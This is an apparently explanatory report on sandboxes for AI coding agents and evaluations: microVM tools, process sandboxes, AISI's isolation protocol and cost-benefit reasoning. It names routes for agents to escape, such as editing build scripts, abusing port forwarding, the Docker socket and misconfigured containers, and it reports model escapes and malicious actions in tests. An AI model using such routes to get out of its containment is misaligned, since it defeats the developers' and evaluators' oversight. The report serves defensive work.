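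### SideKernel and its 23 tests

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for macOS, to address the most common complaints. A developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, and the program starts a microVM that shares the folder and has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already installed. A proxy on the Mac adds the developer's Claude login to outgoing requests, so the login stays out of the microVM after the first sign-in. Each microVM is temporary, but a `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for the next one.

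To compare SideKernel with its rivals, Prasakis listed 22 sandboxes, including his own. He kept those that run locally on a Mac, provide an interactive shell and use microVMs. Six qualified, but he couldn't get one, VibeBox, to work on either of two Macs. He ran 23 tests on the other five. A tool passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total passed |
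|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The three lower-scoring tools did worst on setup, each failing five of the nine setup tests. None came with an agent installed, could save a running sandbox's disk with its newly installed packages, or had a designated store for the agent's login. Two of SideKernel's four failures were in networking. It can block all internet access except to Claude's servers, but the developer can't allow other sites, and it doesn't record which sites the agent contacts. Docker Sandboxes lets the developer allow other sites and keeps a record of the sites the agent contacts.

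The main weakness of the study is that Prasakis tested his own tool. He fixed the pass criteria before each round of testing, and he says that a study with several independent testers would have been better. But he used the results to improve SideKernel between rounds, so he may have fitted the tool to the tests.

The tie at the top depends on which tests he chose. Only SideKernel passed three of them: pasting an image into Claude, copying text out, and reusing the Mac's existing Claude login. Without those three, Docker Sandboxes would have passed 19 of 20 and SideKernel 16. However, the scoring of a file-transfer test worked against SideKernel. The test's definition rules out commands typed on the host, but Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM each passed it with such a command. Under the written rule, they would have scored 18, 11 and 11.

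The gap between the top two and the rest remains after either change. Part of the gap exists because Microsandbox and SmolVM are mainly for programs that create sandboxes automatically, not for people working in a terminal.

### Sharing the project folder

Developers usually want to keep their editor on the laptop while the agent works on the same files in the guest. The private virtual disk that Firecracker gives each microVM doesn't allow this. SideKernel instead shares the folder through virtio-fs, which Firecracker's developers rejected for security reasons. Sharing the folder this way therefore gives up some of the protection that a microVM can offer.

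All five tools failed the same file-sharing test. When Prasakis edited a file on the Mac, a program watching that file in the guest received no notification. Linux normally sends these notifications when a change goes through its own kernel, but an edit on the Mac goes through the Mac's kernel. A development server that reloads whenever the code changes would therefore keep running the old version. The developer can restart the server or, if it has the option, set it to check the files every second or so.

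The shared folder also gives an agent a way out of the sandbox without an exploit. The agent can change a build script in the folder, and the developer may later run that script on the laptop. This can happen even with Docker's sandboxes, which Docker says have "no path back to the host". Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any sandbox with write access to a project can still modify the project's code. Some tools protect the most dangerous files, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. They can't protect the build script if editing it is part of the agent's job, so the developer has to read the changes before running the script.

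File ownership causes more trouble on Linux. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* explains how to run ordinary containers as microVMs with Podman, a program similar to Docker, and an add-on called krun. Starting a microVM takes just one extra option, `--runtime=krun`, but sharing a project with it takes more work.

Linux records a file's owner as a number, and krun always starts the guest as root, even if the image specifies another user. Without further settings, the agent's files could end up with a different owner from the developer's. The guide's solution has four parts:

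1. Build the image with a user that has the same number as the developer's account.
2. Tell Podman to translate between the numbers inside and outside the microVM.
3. Relabel the shared files for SELinux, Fedora's extra layer of access control, which would otherwise block the microVM from using them.
4. Add a startup script that switches from root to the ordinary user before the agent starts.

All five Mac tools passed the ownership test without this work. But Microsandbox and SmolVM lost the files' permission settings, so a script that runs on the Mac might not run in the sandbox until someone marks it as executable again.

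### Ports, and containers inside the sandbox

When the agent starts a web server, the developer will probably want to open the site in a browser on the laptop. But *localhost*, the address a computer uses for itself, refers to the guest inside the microVM and to the laptop outside it. The sandbox therefore has to forward the server's port, the numbered channel on which it accepts connections, to the laptop.

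Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru forward only the ports that the developer lists before starting the sandbox. If the agent uses a port that isn't listed, the developer has to restart the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes lets the developer add a port to a running sandbox with a command on the host. SideKernel detects and forwards each new port automatically. This is the most convenient method and the riskiest, because a hostile agent could, for example, put a fake login page on the developer's own localhost.

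Containers are harder to accommodate. Many projects start a database or other service in a container before running their tests, which requires a Docker *daemon*, the background program that creates containers. If the agent is in a container, it could use the laptop's daemon, but Anthropic warns that access to the daemon's socket effectively grants access to the host. The agent could also run a second daemon inside its own container, though Docker says this requires privileges that undermine the isolation.

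Docker Sandboxes avoid both problems by putting a private daemon in each microVM. The daemon can fully control the guest without controlling the laptop, much as privileged containers can in GKE's microVMs. Each sandbox probably has to download and store its own copies of the project's container images, which could use a lot of disk space on a laptop with several agents.

Docker couldn't use Firecracker for Docker Sandboxes because Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, and many developers use macOS or Windows. So its engineers wrote a new VMM that works with the virtualization built into each system. Docker says the result starts fast, but gives no times, and concludes that "There is no tradeoff." The test failures in Docker Sandboxes are small inconveniences, but of a kind that developers notice every day.

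### Memory limits and other defaults

Fedora Magazine warns that krun gives a microVM too little memory by default for a coding agent. When the guest runs out of memory, its kernel kills a process to free some. If that process was running the tests, the agent may see only that they stopped, and start looking for a bug in the project.

The guide's example raises the limit to 4 GiB and gives the guest four processors. Three such sandboxes could occupy 12 GiB of a 16 GiB laptop's memory, because guests tend to keep memory after their tests finish. The developer also needs memory for an editor and a browser, so they may have to run fewer agents or set limits that some test suites will exceed.

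In versions of libkrun (the library behind krun) before 1.8, a bug stopped the Enter key from working in coding agents. msehnout's guide, *Running AI Agents in microVMs*, lists an outdated libkrun in Fedora 44 among the pitfalls. Someone who hit that bug on their first attempt could reasonably conclude that microVMs weren't ready for daily use.

A Linux microVM also can't run native Mac applications, and Prasakis notes that SideKernel is unsuitable for testing them. Developers of these applications need either a macOS virtual machine, which is much heavier, or a sandbox that restricts programs running directly on the Mac.

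### Restricting the process instead

Supporters of lighter tools argue that most of this work is unnecessary. In *Sandlock*, Cong Wang and Yusheng Zheng describe a Linux sandbox that needs no image, guest kernel or administrator access. They aimed to start each command in under 10 ms, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, some lasting only about 50 ms.

Sandlock starts a new process and keeps it from running until the restrictions are in place. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict its own access, limits which files and network ports the process can use. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls. The host kernel enforces both on its own.

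Some of Sandlock's decisions depend on which server a program is connecting to or which program it is about to launch. When a process makes one of these system calls, the kernel pauses it and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it, or perform it on the process's behalf. When the supervisor makes a connection for the process, it uses its own copy of the destination address, so the program can't switch to a forbidden address after the check.

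On a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, for a total of about 6 ms. Docker took roughly 260 ms, 44 times as long. The database program Redis handled about 75,000 writes a second with or without Sandlock. In Docker, its throughput fell to about 76% of normal. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle each network message, a small request and reply between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, an increase too small to notice in a call to a language model.

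Sandlock's developers made these measurements themselves, and Wang works for the company that publishes it. They compared Sandlock only with Docker, not with a microVM. The speed argument is strong only if every command needs its own sandbox. At Firecracker's 125 ms per boot, 40 commands in separate microVMs would spend 5 seconds starting, compared with 0.2 seconds in Sandlock. But Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel use one microVM for a whole session, so the developer waits for one boot.

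Wang and Zheng's reason for giving each command its own rules is that installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow usually don't. Sandlock can withdraw network access when the test runner starts. It can also split a task so that one process reads private data without a network connection, while another uses the network and sees only what the first passes to it. If the task is divided sensibly, this limits what a planted instruction can do. A microVM with one set of rules for the session gives every command the same access.

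Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the developer accepts or discards them. The developer could then easily undo an accidental deletion, whereas the same command in a microVM with a live shared folder would delete the real files.

The host kernel remains exposed, as it is with a container, so one exploitable kernel flaw could give the agent access to everything on the laptop. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, use side channels or exhaust the kernel's resources. They ran ten checks to confirm that its rules worked, but none involved a kernel exploit. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a container's, because its supervisor counts memory requested through certain calls and can miss other growth.

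People who prefer microVMs consider that exclusion too large. The Fedora guide's author stopped relying on containers after a series of kernel bugs that let ordinary users become root, and the same objection applies to Sandlock. Wang and Zheng partly agree and recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine. Fedora Magazine also warns that a microVM "is not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for software that might be dangerous. Prasakis leaves open whether microVMs are safer than policy-based sandboxes such as the Mac's Seatbelt, because the answer depends on which attacks a developer expects.

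When a developer watches an agent work on their own project, the likely dangers are a deleted folder or a stolen key. Either kind of sandbox can prevent most of these if its rules are strict. The case for a microVM is stronger when the agent runs unattended on code from strangers. A developer could also run Sandlock inside a microVM running Linux 6.12 or later, and get separate rules for each command without relying on the laptop's kernel to enforce them.

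### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Anthropic and OpenAI build process-level sandboxes into their coding agents. The sandboxes use Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a small program that uses namespaces to create a restricted environment.

The main selling point of sandboxes for coding agents is convenience. Without one, a cautious developer has to approve the agent's commands one by one. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that sandboxing its coding agent, Codex, "reduces approval fatigue" because Codex can run routine commands without asking. A sandbox can therefore make an agent easier to use overall, at least until something fails inside it.

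The two products have different defaults, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

| | Claude Code | Codex on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network access | Asks about each new site, in the manual mode | Off |
| A command that needs more access | Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval |

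Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and some add-ons run with the developer's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The network rules make those files harder to steal, but an operator has to list them to stop the commands from reading them. With SideKernel, by contrast, the guest can access only the project folder and whatever else the developer shares.

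Anthropic documents many programs that fail in its sandbox. The test runner Jest can hang because a file-watching program it uses doesn't work there. Docker and most database drivers fail, and on a Mac, Git fails when it connects over SSH. Sandboxed commands also can't connect directly to a server on the developer's machine. On a Mac, the developer can allow this with a setting, but it gives commands access to every service on localhost, including any that don't require a password. The setting has no effect on Linux.

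Developers usually fix this by excluding the troublesome command from the sandbox. If they exclude `docker compose`, for example, the agent can edit the project's Compose file and then have Docker run it with the developer's full access. Each exception solves a problem, but enough of them can remove most of the protection while the sandbox still appears to be on.

The sandbox can also be off by accident, because Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case, and can also stop it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. These settings make the sandbox more dependable, but a developer whose tests need Docker will have to ask for an exception or work somewhere else.

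Codex has a similar problem inside containers, which may block the Linux features that its sandbox needs. OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. It recommends this only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the developer's Codex login.

For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its own process-level *sandbox runtime*. It rates the setup effort as low for the runtime and high for a virtual machine, but also mentions Docker Sandboxes as a ready-made option. Anthropic also runs Claude Code sessions in virtual machines on its own servers, and OpenAI runs Codex in containers on its servers, so developers who use these services don't have to build the sandbox themselves.

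## The UK AI Security Institute: matching isolation to risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its tests range from coding exercises to simulated cyber-attacks, and a sandbox strong enough for the attacks would be needlessly awkward for the exercises. In August 2025 AISI released sandboxing plugins for Inspect, the evaluation framework that Hawk also uses, with a protocol for choosing a level of isolation. In its Engineering Playbook, a guide to its methods published in 2026, AISI describes this approach as "matching containment to the risk of the work".

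According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the main worry in 2025 was an agent damaging infrastructure by accident. But AISI was also running more tests in which the agent deliberately tries to escape, and was researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted.

Building such a system from scratch takes a lot of work. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, dropped its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. It cited features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents.

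### Keeping the model outside the sandbox

Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox and sends in only the work that the model requests. If an agent wants to list the files in a folder, for example:

1. Inspect sends the conversation to the model, which replies with a request to run `ls`.
2. Inspect's shell tool passes the command to the sandbox.
3. The sandbox runs it and returns the output.
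4. Inspect adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

As in Hawk, the sandbox therefore needs no key for the model. An evaluator can also replace a container with a virtual machine without moving the program that runs the agent's loop.

However, AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that even with a sandbox turned on, each tool's code runs in Inspect's own process, and only the work it sends through the `sandbox()` function is isolated. If an evaluator writes a tool that runs the model's Python code directly, that code runs on the evaluator's machine, however strong the sandbox is. AISI also says that a future agent might use the output returned from the sandbox to attack Inspect's Python code.

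The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox:

| Plugin | What it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers on a single machine | Getting started, and most simple tests |
| Kubernetes | Containers across a cluster, started and stopped as needed | Larger or more complex environments |
| Proxmox | Full virtual machines | High-risk tests |

Proxmox manages virtual machines on an organisation's own servers. With the Kubernetes plugin, the strength of the boundary depends on the cluster, which can run its pods as plain containers, behind gVisor or in microVMs, as Hawk does. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists several later additions, including virtual machines on AWS and containers run by the cloud companies Modal and Daytona.

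### Three separate decisions

AISI's protocol grades isolation on three axes. *Tooling* covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. *Host* covers how hard it is for the model to escape or damage the machine underneath. *Network* covers which outside systems it can reach, including the internet.

The evaluator has to decide each axis separately, because strength on one doesn't compensate for weakness on another. In AISI's own cyber tests in 2026, two models took 19 malicious actions against outside targets in 10 of 122 runs, CyberScoop reported. These tests ran in virtual machines, and AISI said that no agent had escaped its sandbox, according to the software company SoftwareSeni. The agents could reach outside targets without escaping because they had internet access.

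Suppose an evaluator has two tests to run. In the first, an agent fixes small Python bugs that the evaluator wrote, and a mistake would do little harm. In the second, it has to break into a target machine built for the test. AISI leaves these decisions to the senior person responsible for each evaluation and its technical lead, so the settings below are only one reasonable choice:

| Axis | Coding test | Cyber test |
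|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Shell, Python and a file editor | The same tools plus security software, but no web search |
| Host | One Docker container | Two Proxmox virtual machines, for the agent and the target |
| Network | None | A private network between the two machines |

### What the coding test costs

The coding test needs very little setup. Inspect can build the container from an ordinary Dockerfile, and it generates settings that turn the network off. The evaluator has to put every package in the image beforehand, but can then run the tests without an allowlist or a proxy.

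An evaluator can easily undo this default by accident. If they write a Compose file to raise the memory limit, that file replaces all of Inspect's generated settings, including the one that turns off the network. Docker then leaves the network open by default unless the new file contains `network_mode: none`, whereas Hawk would keep it closed.

Some of the remaining work is easy to overlook:

- **Patching.** Inspect checks that Docker is new enough to have the features it needs, but not that it has the latest security fixes. The evaluator is responsible for patching Docker, the container runtime and the host's operating system.
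- **Running many tests at once.** By default, Inspect runs two Docker sandboxes per processor, or 32 on a machine with 16. AISI says that anyone running more than 30 at once should also change how Docker assigns network addresses.
- **Long output.** Inspect keeps only the last 10 MB of each output stream from a command, and still reports success. If a test suite prints its first error before that, the agent never sees it. The command can write to a file instead.

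Debugging is as easy as with any other container. If the evaluator starts the test with `--no-sandbox-cleanup`, they can open a shell in the container after the agent has finished.

In exchange for this convenience, the evaluator lets the agent's commands reach the host kernel directly. AISI warns that a capable model may become root inside its container, so running the agent as an ordinary user isn't enough protection. Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to the host's folders, because an agent could otherwise change a Compose file there and give later tests more access than the evaluator intended.

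### What the cyber test costs

The Proxmox plugin doesn't accept a Dockerfile. The team has to build a disk image for each virtual machine, set up the private network, and maintain the servers that run Proxmox. A test that runs in Docker may need a lot of conversion before it runs on Proxmox.

Containers also use less memory than virtual machines. One of AISI's Docker examples allows 0.5 GB for the agent's container and 1 GB for the target's, so a server with 64 GB available could hold 42 such pairs at their limits. If the agent and target each ran in a virtual machine that needed another 1 GB for its own operating system, the same server could hold 18 pairs.

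The team has to check the tooling axis as well as the virtual machines. As in Hawk, the sandbox's network rules don't apply to web search or to any custom tool that contacts the internet from Inspect's own process.

Using Hawk's microVMs instead would let the team keep its Docker files, but METR lists limits that matter particularly for cyber tests. In a Nitro Sandbox, a debugger can attach only to a program it started itself. 32-bit programs don't run, although a test might well target one. An operator can choose a guest that supports them, but METR says this guest is weaker in one respect. Each container has a fixed amount of processor time and memory, and can't borrow more for a short burst. With Kata, the first sandbox from a large image on a new machine can take several minutes to start, because the image has to be copied to the virtual machine's disk.

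None of Hawk's stronger sandboxes supports GPU passthrough. If the person launching a test allows GPU use, the part of the test that needs the GPU runs in an ordinary container that shares the host kernel, even when Hawk's isolation level is set to "strict".

### How much of the host the agent can attack

The main benefit of a virtual machine is that the agent's code can reach less of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues, who built Firecracker, cite three earlier studies that help estimate how much less.

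Tsai and colleagues, who produced the count of 224 system calls for a typical Ubuntu installation, also found that QEMU alone could need up to 270, more than any other package they examined. A virtual machine therefore doesn't automatically reduce the number of host system calls in use. But QEMU makes those calls, so the agent has to take over QEMU before it can choose them freely.

| Arrangement | What the agent's code reaches first | Host system calls available after taking that over |
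|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel, through the container's filter | Not applicable, because the attacker already controls the host |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The few that gVisor's filter allows |
| QEMU with no filter | KVM and QEMU's emulated devices | All of them, roughly 400 |
| Firecracker with its jailer | KVM and a few emulated devices | 24, plus 30 ioctl variants |

The last column assumes that the attacker takes over the Sentry or the VMM. A successful attack on KVM skips that step, because KVM is part of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues put KVM at about 120,000 lines of code, more than twice the size of Firecracker. A container normally can't reach that code, so moving from a container to a microVM removes a large attack surface but adds a smaller one. Of Firecracker's 30 permitted ioctl variants, 22 control KVM.

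Williams and colleagues measured which host kernel functions ran. Virtual machines used fewer of them than ordinary programs did, but more than a design that moved much of the operating system into the program itself. gVisor is similar to that design but is a separate system, so the result doesn't prove that gVisor exposes less of the host kernel than Firecracker does.

In the third study, Li and colleagues found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in code that programs use often. Agache and colleagues say that, in their experience, a VMM mostly uses that same code. Together, these are a good reason to expect a large benefit from a small, predictable VMM. But the evidence is indirect because it relies on the engineers' own impression of which code a VMM uses, and an attacker needs only one usable bug.

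These studies date from 2020 or earlier, and Tsai and colleagues examined a 2015 version of Ubuntu. Current counts will differ, but the basic reason for the reduction hasn't changed.

Testing the boundary from inside can give misleading results. METR notes that gVisor can appear less secure than a plain container because it lets programs create new namespaces and write to system files that a container would lock. gVisor's Sentry imitates these namespaces and files, and writing to the files doesn't affect the host. METR therefore advises evaluators to score an escape test by whether the agent reached the host rather than by how dangerous an interface looks.

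### Why counting vulnerabilities can mislead

Public databases such as NVD list known flaws in container runtimes, the Linux kernel, gVisor, KVM and Firecracker. Counting each component's entries from 2025 and 2026 would be a poor way to judge which sandbox is safest.

The components do different jobs, so an entry for one isn't equivalent to an entry for another. A reachable flaw in the host kernel may be enough to escape from a container, while a flaw in the Sentry normally gives an attacker only the first of the two steps needed to escape. The Linux total also includes KVM's flaws, which most containers can't reach, and many flaws in drivers that a particular host never loads. A small total can mean that the code is sound or that few people have examined it.

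Severity scores have a similar problem, because they can't reflect every operator's setup. The danger from the Firecracker flaw described in the Lambda case, for example, depended on conditions that only some operators meet, so a single score would overstate it for some operators and understate it for others.

How quickly an operator installs fixes can matter more than the number of flaws. Suppose a container setup has six reachable flaws in a year, and the operator patches each one five days after publication. A microVM setup has only one, but the operator takes 60 days to patch it because long agent sessions delay the update. The containers are exposed to a published flaw for 30 days, if the five-day periods don't overlap, and the microVMs for 60. This comparison leaves out the time before publication, when an attacker may know about a flaw that the operator doesn't.

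Some of the easiest escapes don't involve a listed vulnerability. AISI warns that privileged containers, host devices and access to Docker's control socket can give an agent access to the host. Vulnerability counts omit these because they are configuration choices. A count for gVisor would also omit flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which matter to any sandbox with a GPU.

An operator would find a record more useful if it listed only the flaws its workload could reach, with the dates when each fix appeared and when every host was running it. The operator could compile this for its own machines, but it might not apply to anyone else's.

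### When the stronger boundary is worth its cost

In 2026, AISI found that advanced models could often escape from containers with common misconfigurations. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reported escapes from an ordinary virtual machine. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that escape from either is impossible.

The stronger boundary is worth buying when:

(chance of escape with the weaker boundary − chance with the stronger one) × loss from an escape > added cost

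The probabilities and losses below are invented to show how the rule works. Each probability is the chance of at least one escape in the whole batch.

For the coding test, suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 sessions on machines with no keys or private data. An escape would cost $2,000, because somebody would have to wipe one machine, investigate and repeat some tests. Suppose also that the chance of an escape over the whole run is 1% with containers and 0.1% with microVMs. The microVMs then reduce the expected loss by 0.9% of $2,000, or $18.

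In the hosting example, the extra memory for 1,000 sessions cost $7.02. If that were the only expense, microVMs would be worth it. But one hour of an engineer's time at $100 raises the added cost to about $107, which makes containers the better choice. To be worth that, microVMs would have to reduce the chance of escape by more than 5.4 percentage points.

For the cyber test, suppose that an escape could lead to an attack on another organisation and cost $5 million. Building the virtual machines and running their servers costs $20,000 more than using containers. If the virtual machines reduce the chance of escape from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss falls by $225,000, far more than the extra cost. Even a tenth of that reduction would justify using them, because it would save $22,500.

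| | Coding test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an escape | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Reduction in the chance of escape | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Expected saving | $18 | $225,000 |
| Added cost | $107 | $20,000 |
| Reduction needed to break even | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |

The last row is the most useful because nobody knows the true probabilities. Agache and colleagues call isolation "stubbornly qualitative", unlike goals such as memory overhead, which they could state as numbers. The cyber team only has to judge whether virtual machines reduce the chance of escape by at least 0.4 percentage points, and doesn't need to know whether that chance is 2% or 5%.

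The rule should count only losses that the stronger boundary can prevent. If the cyber test had open internet access, blocking that access might prevent more harm and cost less than using virtual machines.

An operator can also reduce the loss from an escape instead of its probability. Anthropic describes containment as a way to cap the damage an agent can do, and uses a different design for each of its three main agent products. The coding test's low figure depends on its machines not holding keys to the evaluator's other systems. If they did, an escape might cost $200,000 instead of $2,000, and microVMs would save an expected $1,800. Moving the keys elsewhere could be cheaper than moving the tests to microVMs.

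### When every sandbox has the same flaw

In the coding example so far, an escape affects one machine. Now suppose that the 1,000 sessions run at the same time on 100 machines, all with the same kernel and container runtime. If the agent can exploit a flaw on one machine, it can probably exploit it on the others.

Suppose the 1% is the chance that the containers have a flaw of this kind and the agent uses it everywhere. An escape would then affect 100 machines and cost $200,000. If microVMs reduce the chance to 0.1%, they save an expected $1,800, far more than their added cost of $107. They are now worth using for the harmless coding test, even though the chance of something going wrong with containers is the same as before.

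This result depends on what the 1% refers to. If the evaluator had started with a 0.01% chance of escape for each machine, the average loss with containers would be $20 whether the escapes were independent or all happened together. Shared flaws would make losses much rarer but 100 times as large. The average would rise only if the damage grew faster than the number of machines. That might well happen, because an evaluator who loses one machine can carry on with the other 99, but losing all 100 leaves no trusted machine on which to investigate.

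Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from past runs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no escapes, the chance of an escape per run is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. But if all 1,000 runs used the same model against the same software, they are closer to one test repeated many times. A new model or a newly published flaw could change the result for every sandbox at once.

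MicroVMs can share flaws too, because all 1,000 would normally use the same versions of KVM and the VMM. The remaining 0.1% chance therefore still means an expected loss of $200. Running half the sessions behind gVisor and half in microVMs would limit how many a single flaw could expose, unless the flaw was in a component both use. However, the agent could then look for flaws in either boundary, and the operator would have to patch both systems.

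A cheaper precaution is to start with a few machines. METR already recommends a small first run, mainly to catch settings that Hawk will reject. If the coding test began on ten of the 100 machines, a shared flaw discovered there would cost $20,000 instead of $200,000. This works only if the agent attempts the escape in the first group and somebody notices before starting the rest.
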